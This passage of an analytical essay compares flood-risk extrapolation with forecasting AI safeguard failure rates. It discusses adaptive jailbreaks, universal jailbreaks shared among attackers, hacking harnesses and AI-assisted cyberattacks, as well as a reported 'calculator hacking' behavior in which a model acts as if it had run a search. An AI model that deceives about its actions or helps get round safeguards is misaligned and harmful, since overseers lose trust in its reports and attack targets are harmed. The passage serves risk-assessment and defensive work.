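They may also treat factors as independent when those factors reinforce each other. Suppose, for illustration, that a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, and that better prompts, better tools and more computing time each double that rate when tested separately. Adding the three gains to the original rate gives 8%. But if each improvement still doubles the rate when combined with the others, an attacker who uses all three will succeed 16% of the time. Testers should therefore try the strongest combination, even though it costs more than testing each improvement alone.

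Koutsoyiannis saw no sign of a limit in Hershfield's data because the highest values did not level off. AI testers can check for a limit in a similar way by plotting their best result against the effort they put in. If it is still rising when the money runs out, they have not found the maximum. For example, OpenAI forecast that gpt-oss would solve more hacking problems with more attempts, so its result was still improving with effort. If the best result has leveled off, testers may have found the maximum, or they may only have run out of ideas.

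### Limits on the attacker

Developers might find a firmer upper limit by looking at the attacker instead of the model. Attackers have limited time, money, equipment and access, and a developer can control some of these. For example, a company that hosts its model can close an account after a certain number of suspicious queries.

Suppose an attacker can open 50 accounts and send 200 queries from each before the developer closes them, which limits the attacker to 10,000 attempts. If the best query has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing the dangerous answer, the attacker has about a 1% chance of getting it, but if the query's chance is 1 in 1,000, success is almost certain. The limit on attempts is therefore useful only if the developer also has an upper limit on each attempt's chance of success. Meteorologists have the same difficulty with rainfall, because they can set an upper limit on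 the moisture in the air but not on the speed of the updraft.

The developer of an open-weight model can't count attempts or close accounts, so the main limit on an attacker is their budget. Even that may not limit cyberattacks much, judging by how cheaply GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network, although that network had no active defenders.

A practical limit is more plausible for biological weapons, because an attacker who has instructions must still obtain materials, work with them successfully and avoid discovery. People outside the AI company can check some of these barriers, for instance by testing whether suppliers refuse suspicious orders, and the results don't depend on how well anyone has tested the model. But a well-equipped group may get past barriers that would stop an individual.

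A practical limit is also firm only if the model can't help the attacker get around it. A developer who assumes that attackers will lack laboratory skill, and then releases a model that can teach it, is wrongly treating attackers' skill as independent of the model's capabilities. A supplier's refusal to sell a controlled material is a stronger barrier if the model can't suggest a substitute or another way to obtain it.

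## How far can a failure rate be extrapolated?

An analyst who extends a frequency curve beyond the data doesn't have to assume that a maximum exists, but does have to assume that events too rare to appear in the record follow the same curve as the recorded ones. This assumption may be harmless for a small extension, but dam engineers often extend a curve a hundredfold, and AI developers may need to extend one a millionfold.

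### Three curves for one station

On a generalized extreme value (GEV) curve whose shape ξ isn't zero, the depth with annual exceedance probability p is:

x = μ + (σ/ξ) × {[−ln(1 − p)]^(−ξ) − 1}

The next table uses the illustrative station with a location μ of 100 mm and a scale σ of 30 mm.

| Shape | 10-year rainfall | 100-year rainfall | 10,000-year rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 160 mm | 211 mm | 281 mm |
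| 0 | 168 mm | 238 mm | 376 mm |
| 0.1 | 176 mm | 275 mm | 554 mm |

At 100 years, the highest estimate is about 30% above the lowest. At 10,000 years, it is nearly double.

The probabilities differ far more than the depths. Suppose an engineer assumes a shape of zero and builds a dam that can just withstand 376 mm, the 10,000-year rainfall under that assumption. If the true shape is 0.1, the chance of more rain than that is about 1 in 680 each year, or 14% over a century. If the true shape is −0.1, the yearly chance is about 1 in 100 billion, and most of the money spent on the spillway was wasted.

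### Why a short record cannot settle the shape

A 50-year record contains about five values above the 10-year level, where the three curves differ by at most 16 mm. Yearly maxima at this station have a standard deviation of about 38 mm, so ordinary variation hides the difference. The curves separate clearly only at depths that the record reaches once or not at all. An analyst also has to estimate location and scale from the same data, and small changes in them can make a curve with the wrong shape fit well.

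Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, analyzes 65 years of maximum sea levels at Port Pirie in South Australia. The best estimate of the shape is −0.05, which implies an upper limit on sea level, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.242 to 0.142 and includes all three shapes in the table. A Gumbel curve, whose shape is zero, fits the data about as well as the full GEV and gives much narrower ranges for rare sea levels. Coles still recommends the GEV's wider ranges, because other shapes remain possible even if a Gumbel curve is plausible.

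The uncertainty is also lopsided. Coles estimates the 100-year sea level at 4.69 meters, with a 95% interval from 4.50 to 5.27. The top of that interval is three times as far from the estimate as the bottom, because the data contain little information about how high the sea could go.

The error shrinks only with the square root of the record's length. Starting from the precision of the Port Pirie record, an analyst would need nearly 1,000 years of data to estimate the shape to within 0.05. A short record can also make the wrong curve look suitable. A Gumbel curve appears to fit part of a 136-year rainfall record from Athens, but not the whole record.

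### Klemeš's objection

The Canadian hydrologist Vít Klemeš thought there was a more basic problem than short records. In *The Improbable Probabilities of Extreme Floods and Droughts* (Klemeš, 1989), he accepted that a fitted curve can summarize observations and fill the gaps between them. Beyond the observations, he argued, a "model" of this sort is only "an inflated name for an interpolation formula". A close fit to past floods does not show how far beyond them the curve still describes what the river can do.

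His best example is eastern Canada, where melting snow causes most of the yearly maximum floods. Occasionally a hurricane reaches the region and causes a much larger flood than snowmelt could. If no hurricane came during the period of record, the analyst's curve will fit the data very well but leave out the process that causes the largest floods.

An illustrative calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose that snowmelt floods follow a known curve, that a hurricane hits the catchment in one year out of 200, and that half of these hurricanes cause a flood larger than the 10,000-year snowmelt flood. The yearly chance of a flood that large is then about 1 in 385, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that the snowmelt curve gives. Yet a 50-year record has a 78% chance of containing no hurricane, and no test of fit on such a record could reveal the mistake.

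Modern research on storms supports Klemeš. The National Academies report that tropical cyclones produced five of the ten rainiest four-day storms over areas of about 50,000 square kilometers, although they are less common than some other kinds of storm. Rotating thunderstorms can produce more than 300 mm of rain an hour, and some researchers think they cause many of the most extreme short downpours. The most extreme storms may therefore be of a different type from those that determined the shape of the rainfall curve.

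Klemeš also saw a paradox in the demand for longer records. A curve fitted to 300 years of floods is statistically more reliable than one fitted to 50, but the climate and the land are less likely to have stayed the same for that long. Extrapolation can also produce absurd results without any warning. An analyst could calculate a million-year flood for the Manitou River, on an island in Lake Huron, but the conditions needed to produce it might destroy the river and the island.

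Klemeš concluded that presenting a wrong number as a good estimate generally leads to worse decisions than admitting that nobody can make a good estimate. In *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions. I* (2000), he argued that more refined mathematics had not made the extrapolated part of the curve any more credible.

### Banqiao and Venezuela

Banqiao Dam, an earth dam in the Chinese province of Henan, is the deadliest example of a flood overwhelming a design based on return periods. Its engineers allowed for at most a 1,000-year flood, from a storm usually given as about 530 mm of rain in three days. In August 1975 the remains of Typhoon Nina stalled over the province, and the wettest gauge recorded about 1,600 mm in three days, more than 1,000 mm of it within 24 hours. Water overtopped the dam, which failed early on August 8, and dozens of smaller dams failed too. Estimates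 of the death toll range from 26,000 to more than 200,000.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the engineers' error, because the wettest gauge always records more than the catchment's average. A single flood above the 1,000-year level also doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, since a country with thousands of dams should expect some. The size of the excess is stronger evidence, because if the curve had been roughly right, a storm that exceeded the 1,000-year rainfall should usually have exceeded it by a modest amount.

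Analysts in Venezuela had used simple extreme value methods to estimate future rainfall and found no particular cause for concern. Then, in December 1999, more than 410 mm fell in a day, almost three times the previous record, and an estimated 30,000 people died. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, reanalyzed the rainfall history and found the event much more plausible than the earlier work had implied.

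At the illustrative station, such a verdict can depend heavily on the shape. Suppose the previous record there equals the 50-year rainfall, and a storm brings three times as much. With a shape of zero, which gives the Gumbel curve, the yearly chance of that storm is about 1 in 95 million. With a shape of 0.1 it is 1 in 82,000, and with 0.2 it is 1 in 7,000. An analyst who chose the Gumbel curve because it fitted well would have treated a very unlikely storm as practically impossible.

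### The statisticians' reply

Coles concedes that extrapolation takes "a leap of faith" and has no simple defense, except that engineers need estimates and should use a method with some rationale. He adds that nobody has proposed a more credible alternative. He also warns that the calculated ranges are lower bounds on the real uncertainty, because they assume that the GEV is the right family of curves.

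In one example, Coles fitted a GEV curve to the breaking strengths of 63 glass fibers. The fit was acceptable, but when extended far enough, the curve predicts negative breaking strengths, which are impossible.

Klemeš had already rejected the argument from necessity. He wrote that hydrologists had been making it for at least 50 years and had used it to put off studying what causes extreme floods. That is a fair complaint about research priorities, but it doesn't help an engineer who must choose a spillway size this year, because declining to estimate a probability doesn't remove the risk.

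Coles and Pericchi offer the better reply that much of the fault lies in careless use. They recommend using all the available data, allowing for change over time, treating the theory as an approximation and accounting fully for uncertainty. Including uncertainty can change an estimate considerably. If an analyst considers the shapes −0.1, 0 and 0.1 equally likely, the chance of more than 376 mm is the average of the three probabilities, about 1 in 1,900. This is five times the probability from the middle curve alone, because the heavy-tailed curve adds far more probability than the light-tailed one can take away.

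This reply has limits too. Coles and Pericchi reanalyzed the Venezuelan data after the disaster, when they knew what a better method ought to find. Averaging over curve shapes also accounts only for the shapes the analyst has thought of, so it would not have revealed Klemeš's hurricane.

### The same limit in software

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion about software in 1993, when aircraft makers were handing more control to computers. Aviation authorities wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they argued that no practical amount of testing could show that software met this limit. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and the rule of three requires three times that much testing without a failure. Even with 1,000 computers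 running at once, the test would take more than 340 years.

Engineers had hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that a majority vote could override one version's mistake. If each of three versions failed once in 1,000 hours and their failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion hours. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming independence at such low rates would take as much testing as confirming the combined failure rate. The same objection applies to an AI developer who multiplies the failure rates of a model's training, its filters and its monitoring.

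Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the argument in terms of belief, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose someone has no idea how often a program fails and treats every possible failure rate as equally likely. After watching it run for t hours without a failure, that person should put the chance of a further s hours without one at:

t ÷ (t + s)

A program that has run cleanly for 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of running cleanly for another 1,000. By the same formula, an AI model that has handled a million queries safely has about a 0.1% chance of handling the next billion safely.

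The formula shows that, even if the program is good, a failure-free test supports confidence only over a period about as long as the test, unless there is some other reason to trust the program.

Time is less of an obstacle for AI developers, because they can run many copies of a model and send a query in seconds. A few billion short queries would be expensive but possible. Writing billions of realistic queries and judging the answers with almost no mistakes would be harder.

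### Starting from the least favorable belief

Engineers usually have other reasons to trust a program, such as a simple design or a record of careful work. Conservative Bayesian inference combines such reasons with test results without overstating them. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the evidence. But few people could honestly specify a whole prior. In the conservative version, the analyst states only one or two beliefs, then calculates the worst result that any prior consistent with them would give.

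Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a safeguard fails no more than once in a million attempts, but has no opinion about how the other 10% of the probability is spread over higher rates. Suppose also that the safeguard then passes 1,000 independent tests. The least favorable prior puts the 90% at exactly one in a million, the highest rate the expert's belief allows, and the other 10% at a single much higher rate.

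That rate is slightly more than 1 in 1,000. A much lower rate would do less harm. At a much higher rate, the safeguard would probably have failed during the tests, so passing them almost rules that out. A safeguard that fails about once in 1,000 attempts has roughly a 35% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so that rate remains a serious possibility.

After updating, the chance that the safeguard fails on the next attempt is at most about 4 in 100,000:

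| Starting point | Chance of failure on the next attempt, after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% sure of one in a million, least favorable prior | At most about 1 in 25,000 |
| Certain of one in a million | At most 1 in a million |

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the conservative figure falls to about 5 in a million. Good evidence other than testing therefore lowers the figure under this method, but by much less than it would if the expert's own estimate were used. The method also makes the key belief explicit, so a reviewer can ask where the 90% came from.

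It is only a partial reply, because the tests can't lower the estimate below the rate in the expert's original belief unless they are large enough to test that rate directly.

For some conventional programs, an expert can argue that the program probably has no relevant fault. If the expert is 90% sure of this before testing, passing the tests can only strengthen that belief, so the chance of never seeing a failure is at least 90%, however long the program runs. This argument is much harder to make for a language model, because the model normally gives every possible token a nonzero probability. It might work for simple software around the model, such as a check that blocks unapproved accounts.

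### From thousands of queries to billions

Jones and colleagues forecast failures by extending a straight line, which is correct only if the tail's shape parameter, measured on their logarithmic score, is zero. Hydrologists make the same assumption when they choose a Gumbel curve. Jones and colleagues tested their method on deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set. They expected it to work for billions of queries, writing that this "only requires slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot".

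The extra distance looks small on such a plot, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extending the line across six powers of ten instead of three. Take the earlier illustrative test, in which the worst of 1,000 queries had a 1-in-10,000 chance of drawing the harmful answer. The next table gives the tail a slight bend, starting from the same point and the same slope:

| Shape of the tail | Highest chance among 100,000 queries | Highest chance among 1 billion queries | Queries that draw the harmful answer more than half the time |
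|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.8% | 9% | None |
| 0 (straight line) | 1.7% | 45% | 1 in 2.4 billion |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 95% | 1 in 8.4 million |

At 100,000 queries, both bent curves are within a factor of about two of the straight line. Jones's team counted a forecast as close if it was within a factor of ten, so its experiments could easily have missed either bend. But at a billion queries a day, the three curves predict about 120 highly dangerous queries every day, one every two or three days, and none ever.

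A developer also cannot measure the bend from the ten scores that the method uses. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives a standard formula in which the error in the shape depends on the number of extreme values. With ten values, the 95% margin is about ±0.6. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 1,500 extreme values, which means about 150,000 queries if these are the top 1% of scores.

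Zhou's experiments on the toxicity of models' answers show how misleading a smaller test can be. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, disturbing a model's inputs appeared to raise the shape parameter by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot's curves had passed a standard test of fit.

The choice of scale also mattered. Toxicity scores can't exceed 1, and many of the worst answers scored just below that limit. Curves fitted to the raw scores gave shape parameters of about 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean an extremely heavy tail. After Zhou stretched the scale near its ends and looked further into the tail, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and zero, and the curves fitted properly. These results concern the severity of answers rather than elicitation probabilities, so they don't refute the straight line, but they are a good reason not to accept a linear fit merely because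 it looks straight.

Some evidence suggests which way Jones's line might bend. In one set of experiments, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the excess grew with the length of the forecast. If that continued, a forecast for a billion queries would overestimate the risk, which is the safer error. But three powers of ten are not enough to tell whether it would continue. Klemeš's objection also applies, because a new group of users, or a new feature such as access to outside tools, could bring in dangerous queries of a type that the test never sampled.

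To justify extrapolating further, a developer would need to show that the line stays straight over a longer range. Calculating the chance of one fixed answer takes little compute, so the developer could test this on tens of millions of queries. The developer could also check that the forecast barely changes when using the top 50 or 100 scores instead of the top ten. Jones and colleagues suggest testing which type of tail fits best and adding uncertainty ranges. Until someone does this, a forecast for a billion queries should at least include results for several plausible tail shapes.

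### A check against real deployments

In July 2026, Williams and colleagues published a rare comparison of forecast misbehavior rates with the rates measured after release. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior by replaying old conversations with new OpenAI models. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts used in their main analysis before looking at the measurements from real use. Across three models, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate.

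The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been a difference between the test system and the live one, not a shortage of data. When the team removed that source of error from its calculations, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

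On average, the forecasts were also no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though the team had predicted before the study that they would be. They were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories. They were more useful where behavior had changed, and were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had moved by at least a factor of 1.5.

Rates also drifted while the same model was in use. For the typical category, they varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this drift, but a developer who forecasts a single fixed rate is still making an assumption like the one Klemeš criticized, that the climate doesn't change.

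All these rates were high enough to measure by counting failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million; the chance of seeing one would be about 10%. Their study therefore tests the easier part of the problem, and a 21-fold error there is a warning for anyone forecasting much rarer events. A developer who needs a failure rate below one in a million and forecasts one in 10 million has a tenfold margin, which a 21-fold underestimate would exceed.

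No one seems to have published a comparable check of a tail forecast. Before release, a developer could record the highest elicitation probability it expects among the first million, 10 million and 100 million queries, then compare those forecasts with measurements from real traffic. The safest starting point would be a model too weak to help with a catastrophe. Accurate forecasts would show that the line can be extrapolated that far, though the developer would still have to fit a new line for each stronger model.

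## Do the estimates survive attackers who adapt?

An estimate of how often an AI model's safeguards fail may be accurate on the day of release and wrong a month later, even if the developer has changed nothing, because people who want to misuse the model look for weak points. They can see which requests the model refuses, change their wording or their tools, and tell others what worked. Flood estimates for dams don't have this problem, because rainfall doesn't depend on where a dam is weak or whether engineers raise its spillway.

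### Queries that attackers choose because they work

Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that real queries resemble the test queries, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

Suppose that one of a million possible queries draws a harmful answer. An attacker who tries 600 at random has about a 0.06% chance of finding it. But if the model's refusals contain hints, and every 100 tries let the attacker rule out nine-tenths of the remaining queries, six rounds reduce the million to one, so 600 tries are enough. The share of dangerous queries is the same in both cases, but it is a good guide only to the risk from people who guess at random.

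The forecast also depends on who writes the queries. Jones and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku as automated red-teamers. In one of their examples, Sonnet's queries had a higher worst-query risk, which also rose faster as the number of queries grew. A developer who had fitted a line to Haiku's queries would have underestimated the risk from the same number of Sonnet's queries, and the error would have grown with the number of queries forecast. A skilled person who learns from each reply might do better than either model.

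Testers who adapt their attacks to a model's defenses have repeatedly broken safeguards that stopped nearly everything in a fixed test set.

Developers can respond by measuring effort instead of a failure rate per query. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who pays red-teamers to get past the safeguards and records how many harmful requests each one fulfills in a given time. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would spend that long. This measure allows for adaptation because the red-teamers adapt too, but it is reliable only if they are at least as capable and motivated as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues consider only novices with less than $30,000, so their argument doesn't cover a well-funded group.

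### When a worst-case bound goes out of date

A new jailbreak can't make a worst-case estimate too low if the testers already assumed that the safeguards had failed. This is an advantage over forecasting. But attackers may also learn to do more with the same model, which could make the estimate too low.

Many attackers now use a harness, which is software that guides a model through a long task and manages its memory and tools. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that a good harness can make even older open-weight models, such as China's DeepSeek, powerful hacking tools. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. According to Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, the AI agent found and exploited a database flaw within 90 minutes,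 with almost no further instructions. Someone who had tested the same model with weaker tools could have concluded that it was incapable of such an attack.

A stronger model can make an old bound obsolete even faster. GPT-6 Astra took over the UK's Zero Energy network, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to do in every attempt. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the leading models changes the risk for every organization.

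Estimates of the probable maximum flood (PMF) also go out of date, often because meteorologists learn of a storm that was possible all along. A bound on an AI model's abilities, however, can be correct when testers set it and become wrong when somebody writes better software.

### One method, many attackers

Failure rates per query or per attacker can also mislead when many failures share a cause. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as an easily applied method for rewriting any question so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. If someone who finds one publishes or sells it, many others can use it.

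Suppose 1,000 attackers each have an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%, and the expected number of successes is 0.1. Now suppose they all use the same method, which has a 1% chance of working for everyone and otherwise works for no one. The probability that at least one succeeds falls to 1%, but the expected number of successes rises to 10.

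That comparison changes two things at once, because each attacker's own chance has also risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The next table separates the two effects by adding a shared method with only a 1-in-10,000 chance of working. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

| Case | Each attacker's chance | Chance of any success | Expected successes | Successes if there are any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
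| Independent attackers | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 | Usually 1 |
| Shared method, 1-in-10,000 chance of working | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Shared method, 1% chance of working | 1 in 100 | 1% | 10 | 1,000 |

Sharing a method does not by itself change the expected number of successes, but it replaces occasional single successes with a very small chance of 1,000 at once. A developer who looks only at the rate per attacker would miss this difference. Looking only at the chance of any success would be a worse mistake, because the developer would judge the method with a 1% chance of working to be safer than the independent attackers, although it leads to 100 times as many expected successes.

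That mistake matters most when each success adds more damage, as it would if each one shut down a different hospital. It matters less if one success starts a worldwide epidemic, because another 999 may add little further harm.

A shared cause also makes a record of no successful attacks less informative. Suppose all 1,000 attackers fail and the developer treats them as independent tests. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on each attacker's chance of success. But if they all relied on the method with a 1% chance of working, the developer has seen only one test of that method. There was a 99% chance that all of them would fail, and each attacker's true chance of success was 1%, more than three times the supposed limit.

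Dam failures can have a shared cause too. The storm that destroyed Banqiao Dam also destroyed dozens of smaller dams. But it affected only one region, while a jailbreak can work wherever people have access to the model.

Attacks on shared online services have a similar effect. On November 13, 2026, a cyberattack on KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). Anyone who assumed those companies' risks were independent would have considered so many breaches from one day's attack practically impossible.

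### How fast attack rates changed in late 2026

The expected number of catastrophes also depends on how many people attack. Data on ordinary cyberattacks show how quickly that number might change.

Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, requires companies to report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. The next table gives the number of reports involving unauthorized access in 2026, from the Commission's summary of recent trends, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). The daily averages are calculated from its figures.

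| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in early October was about five times September's. The Commission received 2,094 reports in a little over six months, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to *Double Trouble* (2026).

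Extrapolation would have badly underestimated the number of reports in October. Reports rose by 29% from August to September. An analyst who expected the same rise again would have forecast about 200 reports for the first 16 days of October, less than a quarter of the actual number.

The Commission doesn't break the figures down by attack method, so they don't show how much of the increase was due to AI. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office thinks attackers probably used AI to find and breach their targets, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026), a Japanese news report, but the report doesn't estimate how often.

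The number of reports is also an imperfect measure of the number of attacks. The totals are preliminary and leave out some sectors, including finance and telecommunications. A company and its contractor may both report the same incident, so one attack on a shared service can produce many reports. A government minister warned the public about the leaks on October 6, and businesses received an official alert on October 9. This publicity could also have raised the count by prompting more businesses to look for breaches.

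The British evidence links the attacks to AI more directly but includes no counts. In November, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using automated hacking tools that developers had built for red-teaming. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) adds that the agency did not find attackers exploiting new kinds of weakness. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but some might have happened without it.

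The rise also took time to recognize. Martin reported on September 22 that attacks had not yet increased in line with the record number of software fixes (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026), and reported much the same on November 3 (*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. These statements may rest on different measures, but they suggest that attacks can increase for weeks before officials are confident of it.

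None of these figures measures catastrophic misuse, and most data thieves have no interest in mass casualties. The figures are a reason not to assume that the number of attackers will stay constant, but they can't be used to forecast how many will attempt a catastrophe.

### The comparison with climate change

Climate change also makes past records a poor guide to the future, but usually much more slowly. Rainfall like Hurricane Harvey's took more than a century to become a few times as likely, while the rate of breach reports in Japan rose about fivefold in a few weeks.

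Hydrologists also know why the atmosphere can hold more water as it warms, and can state the climate period an estimate covers, as the new definition of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) requires. AI developers have no comparable physical law for predicting how many people will attack a new model or what tools they will use, but they can still date each estimate and say how long they expect it to hold.

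Safeguards can also change the threat itself, whereas a stronger dam doesn't affect the rain. If a developer blocks one jailbreak, attackers may look for another, but some may give up. Clymer and colleagues rely on some giving up when they estimate how much time attackers are willing to spend. But the benefit is smaller if attackers who give up on one model switch to another.

### Shortening the period an estimate must cover

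Engineers choose a spillway size that has to work for decades, but a company that hosts its own AI model can change its safeguards at any time. An estimate of the failure rate therefore needs to hold only until the company can notice a problem and respond.

In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates the model and its filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and it buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice attacker to buy. Red-teamers keep looking for weaknesses after release, and the developer updates the risk estimate with their results. Before that estimate reaches an agreed threshold, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

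Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this response, a figure they call arbitrary. The developer relies on a measured level of protection in normal times, but must also set an upper bound on the risk over that month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

A fast response can reduce the risk considerably even if safeguards fail just as often. Suppose, for illustration, that a new universal jailbreak appears once a year, and that attackers would cause one extra catastrophe every ten years if they always had a working jailbreak. If each jailbreak works for 30 days, the expected rate is about one extra catastrophe every 120 years. If the developer blocks each one within a day, the rate falls to about one every 3,650 years.

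This calculation assumes that the danger builds up evenly while the jailbreak works. An attacker who needs weeks of advice would lose access partway through, but one who needs a single answer could copy it within minutes. The calculation is therefore more reassuring for long, difficult projects than for tasks that depend on one piece of information.

Developers also have to update their estimates as fast as the threat changes. If the number of attacks doubled every week, a forecast based on last week's number would be too low by a factor of two, and one based on a number from 30 days ago by a factor of about 20. Refitting the forecast to live queries, as Jones and colleagues suggest, would account for what attackers actually ask, but a new jailbreak could still cause a sudden jump in failures that developers could not have predicted from earlier queries.

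Companies already do some of this. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users. The company catches some attackers, but we can't tell from the number of bans how many it misses.

### Where a rapid response fails

A developer can't fix a failure that nobody notices. The NCSC says that today's automated attacks are easy to detect because they generate so much activity, but warns that future tools may be stealthier. That activity is also visible mainly to the organization under attack, while the AI developer may see only a series of ordinary-looking requests.

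Account bans work poorly if attackers can easily get new accounts. Identity checks make this harder, but some attackers buy access to models from illegal resellers and can switch resellers when a company closes an account. Rapid fixes can also cause problems. Johnson reports that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have contributed to outages in the United States.

Almost none of these measures work once a developer has published a model's weights, so a worst-case bound for that model has to hold for as long as people keep copies. Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their argument, which matters because the NCSC names cheap open models as one of the main things attackers combine with the new hacking tools.

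Others can still reduce the harm by strengthening likely targets. According to the NCSC, good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. But many organizations have neglected known weaknesses for years, and the agency's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Biological threats are even harder to respond to in time, because a vaccine against a new pathogen would take months at best, whereas a company can install a software fix within days.

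## What failure rate should be permitted for catastrophic misuse?

An up-to-date estimate of how often safeguards fail is of little use until someone sets a maximum acceptable rate. Dam authorities publish limits on the risks they will accept. Neither AI companies nor governments have published a limit for safeguard failures, but anyone can calculate one from three numbers: the highest yearly chance of catastrophe that people will tolerate, the number of serious misuse attempts each year, and the chance that a safeguard failure leads to catastrophe.

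### The limits dam authorities use

A tolerable risk is the yearly probability of a given harm that a regulator, company or society agrees to accept. FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) describe it as a risk that people live with for the sake of a benefit, such as water or electricity, but don't regard as negligible. They expect the dam's owner to keep the risk under review and reduce it where practicable. Society, rather than the owner, decides what is tolerable, and FERC acts on society's behalf.

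FERC considers a risk unacceptable, "except in extraordinary circumstances", if it reaches any of these limits:

| Measure | Limit per year |
|---|---|
| Chance that the dam fails | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of death for the person most at risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths | 0.001 |

The imaginary dam in the earlier example has a 0.000045 chance of failing each year and 0.005 expected deaths a year. It easily meets the first limit, but its expected deaths are five times the third limit because a failure would kill so many people.

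Engineers plot these risks on an F–N chart, which shows the yearly probability (F) of an event that kills at least a given number of people (N). Both axes are logarithmic, and FERC's limit is a straight line that falls from 1 in 10,000 at ten deaths to 1 in 100,000 at 100 deaths and 1 in a million at 1,000.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) use a similar chart and give a reason for each part of the line. For a failure that would kill up to ten people, the guideline is 1 in 10,000 a year. The average American has about a 0.9% chance of dying in any year, so living below a dam with that failure rate raises the risk by only about one part in 90. Above ten deaths, the guideline falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, which holds dams that could cause mass casualties to a higher standard. It levels off at 1 in a million for 1,000 deaths or more, because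 a stricter guideline would have the agency spend money on very safe dams that it could spend on dams much more likely to fail.

AI developers can't copy all of this, because the limit for individuals is almost useless for a worldwide danger. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe that killed a million people would add only about 1 in 80 million to the average person's yearly risk of death. On its own, the individual limit would permit almost a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone on Earth. A limit for AI misuse therefore has to depend on the total number of deaths.

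The flat part of Reclamation's line is also hard to justify for AI. Reclamation has to share a limited budget among 360 dams and dikes, most of which already exist, while a company can still choose not to release a new model. In that part of the chart, where a failure could kill 1,000 people or more but has a yearly probability below 1 in a million, FERC instead weighs each dam's benefits and risks individually and looks closely at how much confidence the estimate deserves.

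Dam owners who meet the limits must still make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which usually means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Australian guidelines that FERC cites suggest spending up to about ten times the value of the lives saved when a risk is just below the limit, and about three times when it is already very low. FERC recommends calculating this ratio but doesn't require a particular value.

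Reclamation also warns engineers not to design a dam so that its estimated risk falls just below the line. They may not leave out a standard safety feature merely to save money, even if the estimated risk is low. The estimates are so inexact that a dam slightly above the line may be no more dangerous than one slightly below it. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from switching off a filter just because the estimated failure rate was well below the limit.

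### Risk thresholds for AI

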